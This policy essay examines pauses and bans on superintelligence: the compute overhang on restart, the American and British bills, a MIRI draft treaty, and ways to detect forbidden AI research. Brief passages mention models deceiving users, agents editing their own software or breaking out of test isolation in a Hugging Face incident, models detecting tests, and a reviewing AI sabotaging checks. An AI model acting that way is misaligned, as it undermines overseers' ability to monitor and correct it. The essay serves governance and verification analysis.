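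The real jump would probably be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, though they would still buy some to serve customers with existing models. Governments could also prevent most of the jump by limiting chip production and research during the pause, but this would disrupt everyone who uses chips. Restarting gradually would be less disruptive. If a regulator tripled the permitted compute at each step and tested the resulting models before the next one, developers would need about four steps to use up a ninetyfold gain. The regulator would have to resist heavy pressure to skip steps, since companies would be paying for idle data centres the whole time.

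The prospect of a pause can cause stockpiling too. Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide prohibition might gather chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capacity afterwards. A long public negotiation would give them time to do so. The draft agreement's 120 days for registering clusters would begin only when the treaty took effect, so governments would have to start tracking chips well before then to prevent hoarding.

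### What to do with the time

A pause only delays the danger if nobody solves anything during it. In the earlier example of a dangerous gap, AGI is ten years away and a reliable way to control it is twelve years away. If governments stop work on AGI for three years, it arrives in year 13.

- If safety research continues at full speed, the control method arrives in year 12, a year before AGI.
- If safety research runs at half speed during the pause, the method arrives in year 13.5, half a year too late.
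- If safety research stops as well, the method arrives in year 15 and the gap is still two years.

The second case is quite plausible. Under the draft agreement, safety researchers could keep studying existing models, but they would have no new, more capable ones to test their methods on. Companies might also spend less on safety if they had no new product to make safe. A government that orders a pause should therefore also fund safety research and let researchers use the computing capacity that the pause leaves idle.

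OpenAI could make good use of 11 days because it had a definite job, finding and closing the holes in its security. Making a superintelligence safe is a much less definite task. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions and experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, and they are prepared for one lasting decades.

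These conditions are sensible but vague. Experts who disagree today about how hard the problem is may still disagree in twenty years, and a government that wanted to extend the pause could always find some who were unconvinced. A fixed end date avoids this but may let developers resume before it is safe. One compromise is a pause that expires on a set date unless governments vote to renew it, so that its supporters have to show what it has achieved.

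### Whether governments can wait

Many people who reject a pause today would support one if AI became clearly dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan for this case, called "Last-minute Wake-up". Governments would first respond to the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. Waiting would avoid an unnecessary pause, and officials would know more about the danger when they acted.

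Barnett argues that governments may no longer be able to pause by then. Chips may have spread to too many places for anyone to count. Developers may have learned to train one large model across many small clusters, each below the registration threshold. The public may also have come to depend on AI, and AI companies may have gained political power. Barnett thinks some of these changes could be reversed, including companies' influence and states' refusal to accept inspectors, but that others, such as the discovery of a more efficient method, would be almost impossible to reverse.

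His strongest example is a dangerous model that already exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. A company could delete its copy but could not prove to a rival country that no others remained. Governments would then have to monitor how people use even small clusters, rather than just check a limited number of large data centres for forbidden training. If the model could do AI research, it might also find the more efficient methods that most undermine a cap on training.

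A pause may also become easier in some ways over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Inspectors might then not need to gather the chips in declared sites. Accidents can also increase political support for restrictions, as happened to some extent in the summer of 2026. Barnett's list contains mostly changes for the worse, so it does not show by itself that the overall chance of a successful pause is falling.

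Barnett also accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it doesn't show how early, and someone could have used the same reasoning to demand a halt in 2012. It is a better argument for cheap preparations, which he recommends. Governments would track AI chips, keep the equipment for making them in few countries, pay for better monitoring technology, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. Most of these measures would be useful even to a government that never ordered a pause. The main exception is his suggestion to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would have to rent computing capacity from large cloud companies.

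## Bans

Unlike a pause, which ends on a date or when developers meet a condition, a ban stays in force until lawmakers repeal it. Legislators proposed two national bans on superintelligence in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the British parliament on 8 September, and Sanders and Casar introduced the other in the US Congress on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it.

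### Outcomes, activities and purposes

A law can ban an outcome, an activity or a purpose, and criminal law does all three. Homicide laws punish causing a death, drink-driving laws punish driving over the alcohol limit even if the driver gets home safely, and conspiracy laws punish planning a killing that may never happen.

In AI, an outcome ban would forbid anyone to create a superintelligence. It directly targets the feared result and lets developers decide how to comply, but a prosecutor may have no case until the system exists. If the system then escapes human control, punishing its developers won't restore that control. A ban on activities, such as very large training runs, can stop work earlier, but it also stops some harmless projects and misses routes to superintelligence that nobody has thought of. A ban on trying to build superintelligence spares people who are working on something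 else, but it requires proof of intent and doesn't cover accidental creation.

The two bills and the MIRI draft agreement mix these approaches. The Sanders and Casar bill mainly forbids an outcome. Sobel's bill forbids trying to build superintelligence, taking reckless risks of building it, and one specific activity, automating AI research. The draft agreement forbids activities, and its rules for research depend on the research's likely effect.

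The table compares the main terms of the American and British proposals. The American terms come from the sponsors' release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and from Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The British terms come from *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that the campaign group ControlAI wrote for Parliament.

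| | Sanders–Casar bill | Sobel's bill | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
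| Forbidden acts | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or systems with certain "precursor characteristics" | Developing it intentionally or recklessly, deploying or operating it, and automating AI research | Training above the compute ceilings, and research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Exemptions | Less advanced AI escapes the pause | None for good intentions, but some protection for people who report accidents | Work on specific applications that does not advance general capabilities |
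| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | Up to life in prison; for companies, the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | National law for individuals; sanctions against states, with force as a last resort |
| Enforcing body | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary, or an authority that she or he designates | National governments and the treaty's technical body |
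| Route to an international rule | Talks led with the State Department, work with allies, export controls | A legal duty to seek a worldwide ban | The agreement itself, led by the United States and China |

Neither bill has much chance of passing at present. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not support Sobel's bill, although it is considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually need government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The American bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Republicans control Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Sanders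 and Casar want Democrats to make the bill a priority if they win both houses in November, Common Dreams reports in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Whether the American definition reaches existing models

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which includes AGI. Today's leading models probably fit too, since they can translate, write programs, pass professional exams and summarise legal documents at least as well as a typical adult. The wording also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Read literally, the summary would have required the new agency to supervise the destruction of products that hundreds of millions of people use.

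The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, because their bill would let companies resume work on advanced AI once safety rules were in place, and a permanent ban on such systems would leave little to resume. By 23 September they had replaced "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and "a broad range" with "most domains". Under this wording, an AGI that is only about as good as people would not count as superintelligent on performance alone.

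The new wording also doesn't specify whether a system must beat an average person, an expert or the best person alive. It is unclear whether a system exceeds human performance if its answers are no better than an expert's but it produces them fifty times as fast. "Most" may mean just over half, so if a court used the ten components in *A Definition of AGI*, a system that beat people on six and failed completely at the other four could count as a superintelligence without being an AGI.

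An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, has a narrower definition. Congress Docket summarises it as AI that can operate autonomously over long periods, performs at a superhuman level across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. Requiring all three would exclude a highly capable system that only answers questions. It could also exclude a system that someone else is able to make autonomous a week later.

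The Sanders–Casar bill applies more directly to existing models through its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Current models sometimes deceive their users, and a coding agent may be able to edit the software that runs it. A strict regulator could therefore apply the ban to much of today's AI, regardless of how it interprets the main definition. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by changing it. This would work better for knowledge of weapons, which developers can partly filter out of the training data, than for deception, which no known method reliably removes.

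### A ban with a pause attached

The American bill combines several steps of a graduated scheme: the permanent ban, the pause, and a form of licensing. Once the new department has set its rules, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

The pause could last years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. A Department of Artificial Intelligence might be quicker in an emergency, but it would have to recruit scarce experts and defend its rules in court. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by withholding the department's budget, while developers would press it to adopt weak rules quickly. A deadline for the first rules, with a default standard that would take effect if the department missed it, would limit both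 tactics.

The sponsors' release does not define "advanced", although the scope of the pause depends on that definition. Casar has told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. A compute threshold would make his claim about the bill easier to check, though such thresholds have weaknesses.

### How the British bill reaches today's research

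Sobel's bill bans systems that could defeat the authorities, however their abilities compare with those of people. An AI that surpasses humans at mathematics but threatens nobody therefore falls outside the ban. The definition may also cover a narrow weapon, such as a hacking program that could disable police and military communications, and nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the British army.

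The bill therefore relies on precursors that are easier to measure. It names four skills that the Home Secretary must regulate:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons

These capabilities count only when the AI can use them without meaningful human control. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid materially improving them.

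The bill could affect ordinary commercial work, because a model that gets better at programming will often get better at finding and exploiting security flaws. A material improvement in hacking creates a presumption that the developer ran a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought or took it unreasonably. Even so, a company could not train a better general coding model without legal risk unless it had detailed evidence of its precautions.

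The bill treats automated AI research more harshly, making it a crime to try to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage. The hypothetical start-up whose agent writes, runs and improves AI code would probably break this rule. The hypothetical team with a training method that cuts compute tenfold might not, because people do the research and reducing training compute is not a listed precursor. The Home Secretary could add it to the list by regulation. The draft agreement, by contrast, would clearly restrict the training method but might not cover the agent.

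Safety research gets no general exemption. The ban on automated AI research covers work on evaluation methods, so a laboratory could not legally let AI systems run a safety programme by themselves. A team that deliberately trained a model to hack better, in order to test its defences, would also risk breaking the rules. These rules prevent developers from relabelling capabilities work as safety work, but they also rule out automated safety research, which some researchers consider their best chance of keeping up with more capable systems.

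A few of the bill's other provisions are stricter than usual. Its prohibitions bind the Crown and, unlike the EU's AI Act, contain no exemption for military or national security work. A convicted developer would forfeit its model weights, code and research records, which a court would normally order destroyed. The maximum fine for a company with Alphabet's annual revenue of about $400 billion would be about $40 billion.

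The bill applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. It would cover a London team that designs a model and trains it in an American data centre, but the company could move the team abroad. A British ban alone would therefore do more to set an example than to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the measure as a first step toward an international agreement, and Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

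### The statement of October 2025

Both bills followed a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, and Prince Harry. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also signed it, as did President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen.

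The two conditions for lifting the ban are independent. Scientists might agree that a superintelligence would obey its owners, and the public could still refuse it because it would concentrate power or leave people without work. Few other proposals let the public make this second decision. The bills contain neither condition. The American ban is permanent, so supporters of a safe superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

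The statement doesn't specify how to establish consensus or public consent. A survey of AI researchers, a vote of national academies and a referendum could produce different results, and a determined minority of experts could deny that a consensus existed. The statement's brevity probably helped attract signatories who agree on little else, but it also means their signatures are not evidence of support for any particular bill. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

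### Slowing down or prohibiting

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, rejects the calls by AI companies' leaders to "pace" development, arguing that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He expects superintelligence to consist of swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control and that could overpower governments. If so, building it five years later would only postpone the disaster. He would prohibit superintelligence everywhere but let other AI work continue, including for defence.

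Supporters of the American bill add that companies have not kept their own promises to stop. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and argues that none of them has done much to honour these statements. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 partly contradict this claim, but the company chose their length and scope.

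Some employees of the companies agree with the sponsors. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who expects an "existential catastrophe" on the current path and supports a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports a ban because he thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should take that gamble.

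Miotti is right that delay has no value by itself, but he assumes that extra time would not help anyone learn to control superintelligence. Suppose that building it with today's knowledge carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that slowing down to allow five more years of research would halve this to 10%. If governments instead impose a ban that has a 60% chance of holding, and anyone who breaks it is careless enough to double the original risk, the overall risk is 16% (0.4 × 40%), which is worse than slowing down. If the ban has an 80% chance of holding, the risk falls to 8% and the ban is better. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Miotti's conclusion depends on how well a ban would hold as well as on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

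Slowing down and banning are similar positions when the ban has conditions for lifting it. The 2025 statement and the MIRI draft agreement would both allow superintelligence eventually, if researchers learned to make it safe. The practical difference is that a slowdown lets work continue unless someone shows that it is too dangerous, while a conditional ban stops work until someone shows that it is safe. That favours a ban if the first serious mistake could be irreversible, and a slowdown if mistakes are likely to be small and instructive.

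### The case against a ban

Opponents argue first that a ban would stop useful work. Superintelligence might cure diseases that people cannot, so even a perfectly targeted ban could prevent those cures. Real bans would also affect weaker systems. This objection applies most strongly to the American pause and to the draft agreement, whose training ceiling is lower than the compute used for some existing models. It is weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence, because companies could keep improving medical and scientific tools for some time before reaching the banned level.

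They also argue that nobody can test for superintelligence. Gizmodo calls it a "nebulous term" without a clear-cut definition. Identifying it is harder than distinguishing narrow AI from AGI, because the deciding property in all three texts is partly an ability to defeat or destroy people, which no laboratory can test by experiment. Regulators would have to infer it from weaker evidence, such as how well a system hacks or evades monitoring. Engineers also rely on indirect evidence when they license a reactor, but they have a well-tested theory of how reactors fail, and no such theory exists for superintelligence.

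Supporters of a ban must choose between banning only superintelligence itself, which is hard to enforce in time, and banning its precursors, which is easier to enforce but restricts much of the ordinary work they say they want to protect. Sobel's bill is more explicit about restricting this work than its supporters usually are.

Another objection is that developers learn things from gradual development that they could not learn from theory. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in the isolation of test systems while the agents were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI later repaired other weaknesses that its own agents found. If governments had frozen AI development in 2023, researchers would know less about how groups of agents behave. Safety researchers might also have only old models to study, as they might under a pause.

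The prospect of learning from weaker systems is a good argument for allowing research on somewhat stronger ones under close supervision, but it does not justify building superintelligence. Lessons from weak systems help only if strong ones fail in similar ways, and developers might have no chance to apply those lessons to a system that could overpower them. A ban limited to superintelligence would keep most of the benefit of gradual learning if regulators could stop research before that point, but they don't know where that point is.

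### Human reproductive cloning

Supporters of a ban often cite human cloning as a technology the world has successfully refused. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. They had put nuclei from adult cells into 277 eggs with their own nuclei removed, and got one live lamb. The same technique might produce a human baby (reproductive cloning) or embryos that scientists use for research and never put into a womb.

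Governments quickly responded with restrictions on human cloning. President Clinton barred federal money for it in March 1997, and California passed the first state ban that year. A Council of Europe protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings opened for signature in January 1998. In 2001, a British court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Scientists could still get licences to study cloned embryos for up to 14 days.

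The British law bans an activity to prevent an outcome, so prosecutors do not need to wait for a baby or prove why the doctor wanted one. The banned act also comes late in the process, which lets research continue up to a clear physical line. AI has no equally clear act to ban, because the training run that first produces a dangerous system may look much like the run before it.

An international ban proved harder to agree on. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Almost every government opposed the practice, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The negotiations failed, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The same disagreement blocked a federal law in the United States, where the House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning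 in 2001 and 2003 but the Senate did not. Campaigners against superintelligence may face the same choice between a narrow ban with wide support and a broader one that divides their allies.

Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The company Clonaid claimed one in December 2002 but never provided evidence. Law alone cannot explain the lack of credible reports, because many American states had no ban. The US Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over any attempt, but Richard Seed and others talked openly about going abroad.

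Technical difficulty probably did more at first. Chinese scientists did not report the first monkeys cloned with Dolly's method until January 2018. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy monkeys. They also transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells into 42 surrogates, but the two monkeys born soon died. Cloning a person this way would require many egg donors and surrogate mothers, and would probably cause many miscarriages and some infant deaths.

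Demand for human cloning was also weak. Most infertile couples can turn to in vitro fertilisation or donated eggs and sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person. Few companies saw a market worth the risk to their reputation. Legal bans and scientists' disapproval further discouraged respected laboratories from trying to make human cloning safer. It remained difficult partly because the prohibition left little investment in solving the technical problems.

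Rules and scientific disapproval may be less likely to prevent a first attempt when the technique is easier, as the editing of human embryos suggests. Chinese rules and a broad scientific consensus opposed making babies from genetically edited embryos, but in November 2018, six years after researchers had shown how to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may have deterred others.

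Superintelligence differs from cloning in the ways that seem to have mattered most. Companies want it and are spending heavily to remove the technical obstacles, and the first to build it could expect enormous profits or military power. A ban would therefore have to overcome strong demand from the start. It would also need much stricter compliance, because a secretly cloned baby would endanger few people besides the child and its mother, while a single superintelligence might endanger everyone.

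## Detecting forbidden research

A ban deters few people if nobody would notice a breach. Officials have a good chance of noticing a very large training run, but smaller experiments are harder to detect, and a researcher can test a better training method on a handful of machines. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with a research ban, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret and well-guarded project, an established company that usually obeys the law, and a rogue academic with few resources.

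### People, chips, electricity, money and publications

Few people have the skills that AI research needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most capable models. An agency could track where many of those 5,000 work. Doing the same for the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take much more effort, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

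Large data centres are hard to hide because of their electricity use and cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents, while smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. This limit comes from a single open study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

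The MIRI draft agreement covers clusters 625 times smaller than that limit, so officials would have to find most of them through sales records, reporting requirements and informants. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Officials could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for.

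Large hardware purchases are also easier to trace through payments. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million, and payments of that size leave bank records. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000, an ordinary purchase for a university or a small company.

Publications would expose people who break the ban openly, perhaps because they object to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him about a bomb. A worldwide ban would remove this clue, because everyone who obeyed it would have stopped publishing too.

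### How small the experiments can be

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing AI research needs. Barnett studied two open models whose developers had published unusually full details, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in these models or the earlier versions they built on. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in its experiments, and noted the capacity of the hardware.

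The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips of that period. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in less than an hour, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. Nine of the 36 innovations do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, and they needed almost no operations. Some still need many chips at once. For example, one method for spreading a model's memory across machines used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

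Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100 equivalents. The share was similar when he instead limited operations to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100 equivalents in the world. The hypothetical team whose training method cuts compute tenfold would work at this scale, since none of its experiments exceeds 10^21 operations.

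The study may understate the need for computing, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and later tests on larger models. It also excludes innovations that companies have kept secret. But it may overstate the need because these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer.

The computation required was also rising, by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that used a significant number of operations. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s. Research on that scale would be more visible, though still too small for satellites to detect reliably. A ban would also give researchers a strong reason to go back to smaller experiments.

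### Why large tests still matter

A small experiment can suggest that an idea works without showing how much it helps. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who report that many ideas do well in small tests and disappoint in larger ones. Small tests can also understate an idea's benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

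Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and one twenty-ninth to reach a better level, so its advantage grew with scale. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

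Their largest test models had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for big models are extrapolated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. The later study has the advantage of controlled experiments, but neither study tested for such gains in models of today's size.

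If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a secret team might find an important method on a few chips but would struggle to recognise its full value without a larger, more visible cluster. Even so, the eightfold advantage in the smaller comparison was large enough for a team to notice. A team could also keep its discovery secret until the agreement collapsed and then use it at once. Watching the big clusters can therefore prevent the use of a forbidden method more reliably than its discovery.

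### Scher's catalogue

Scher sorts his 28 mechanisms by target. Five of them, including all three in the last group, are not verification in the usual sense but would still give governments more confidence.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans |
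| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what models write |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Limits on AI that can do AI research, protection of model weights and methods |

### Finding secret projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert work. Under the draft agreement, an engineer who realised that her employer was running a hidden AI laboratory could report it through a confidential channel, and officials would compare her account with satellite images, chip sales and electricity records. Any secrecy clause in her contract would be void. Other countries would have to offer her and her family asylum, which matters because her own government might be running the laboratory and could ignore its promise to protect her.

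An informant might also receive a reward. Scher's model for this is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects from offenders and, by his figures, has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would pay no fines, so a treaty would need a separate fund for rewards. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft but mention them as an option, and warn that some states may see them as payment for betraying one's country.

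Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 99% for a project with 500 staff, 39% for one with 50, and 5% for one with five. A state could lower these chances by hiring for loyalty, but it would then have fewer experts to choose from.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and both the host and the accuser would approve the team. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The main weakness is that the agreement's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge whose appointment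 the host country had accepted. He points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections without a right of refusal, but no country has ever requested one.

### Inspectors and software inside companies

Known AI companies are easier to supervise because inspectors know where they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, normally two at each. The draft agreement would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations, including former AI developers. The auditors could attend research meetings, compare experiments with registered plans, and ask why a team needed more chips than expected. Nuclear inspectors mostly check known equipment against known rules, but an AI auditor would have to recognise a forbidden idea, possibly a new one, among thousands of ordinary software changes.

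Automated code review could help with the volume. An AI system would search a company's code, experiment logs and research documents for signs of banned work. It might report that a file contained a new training algorithm without showing the file to a foreign inspector. A person would then investigate. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws.

Outsiders would need proof that the software had examined all the relevant code every time. Scher also warns that the reviewing AI could make mistakes, be manipulated or even sabotage the check. Inspectors could measure some of these failures by planting harmless files that contain forbidden methods and counting how many the software reported. A good score would be only weak evidence that the software could detect methods unlike the planted ones.

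Registering research plans would mainly prevent accidental breaches, but it would also mean that a researcher who hid a project could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules. Inspectors could also test a company's models for unexplained improvements. If a model became much more capable while its developer was supposed to be neither training nor doing research, that would justify an investigation. It would not prove a breach, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be and some models can detect when they are being tested.

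### Reviewing training for new methods

A team doing forbidden research in secret may eventually want a large data centre, and most of those would be monitored. The draft agreement requires a code review before a monitored run, which could expose the team's training method. Inspectors would use software that kept the details of the code private. If they found an unfamiliar algorithm that made general AI cheaper to train, they would stop the run and look for the forbidden research behind it. Scher considers this review especially valuable because it makes a secret discovery harder to use.

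The inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips were running the submitted code. They could repeat parts of the work and check that the results matched, or measure power use and network traffic. Training on many chips needs much faster connections between them than running a finished model does, so slow network cables could limit a data centre to permitted uses. This difference depends on the training methods of 2025, and better methods might remove it.

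*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent ways to check what happens in large data centres. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper concludes that states could get some assurance from the human sources fairly soon, but that the technical checks need much more development before they can resist a determined cheat. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete system of this kind would not monitor the small clusters on which people could have developed half of Barnett's innovations.

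### How much a criminal ban would deter

Most researchers would probably stop even if no inspector were watching them. Companies would lose their investors, universities would refuse the work, and few people want to risk prison. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its former level. He calls this an informal, speculative estimate that depends on credible enforcement.

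If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting research effort by 90% would reduce a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to about 12% a year. The gain over four years would be 1.6-fold instead of 81-fold. Progress would probably slow less than that, because large research communities duplicate work and the people who continued might be unusually able. If the rate of progress fell only with the square root of effort, the four-year gain would be about fourfold. A ban could therefore keep a compute cap effective for considerably longer, even if some researchers broke the ban.

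The estimate is least convincing for secret state projects, whose researchers could expect a salary and protection from prosecution at home. The estimate also depends partly on detection. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, so a severe law that is unlikely to be enforced might deter far less than Scher supposes.

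### When AI systems do the research

Most of the mechanisms for finding covert projects rely on people, who may talk, change jobs or give inconsistent accounts. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years, perhaps before any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need few experts, so it could have almost no potential whistleblowers. It would also need only modest computing, since running a model takes few chips.

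Automation also has an advantage for inspectors, who could read everything a model writes while it works. This would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's notes. But having the records is not enough, as OpenAI showed when it was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

The non-proliferation group is meant to keep such systems from existing or spreading. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and capping the finished model's score on tests of AI research. Inspectors would check the data and then try hard to bring out any hidden ability. These tests can show that a model has an ability but can't yet rule one out. The rule would also make models worse at programming, one of their most valuable uses. Where capable models already exist, governments could require better security for their weights, although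 Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

Computing power might still limit what automated researchers could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if developers have enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have limited effect until someone assembled more chips, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the research. Inspectors would lose that chance if the new methods also worked well on small clusters.

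### Privacy, trade secrets and political freedom

The measures differ widely in how much they intrude. A whistleblower channel collects information only from people who choose to use it. Employee-monitoring software may record everything a researcher does on a work computer, and a stricter measure would confine researchers to secure rooms without their phones. Monitoring what AI models write would also affect people outside AI research, because they ask these models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Automated screening that passes only suspected violations to a person would reduce the intrusion, but users would have to trust both the software and whoever sets its rules.

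Companies would worry about trade secrets, especially with auditors from a rival country on site. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would pass on only information relevant to compliance, and Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That would protect their secrets but give other countries less access to some of the sites they distrust most.

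A government could use the same powers against its critics. A register of researchers, a record of their movements and a right to search their computers would be useful to an authoritarian state. Scher acknowledges the risk of political repression and of harm to legitimate research. The proposed safeguards include a representative of the researcher's own country at interviews and judicial approval for searches. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as disabling chips remotely. The home-country representative could protect a researcher from foreign inspectors but would offer little protection from her own government.

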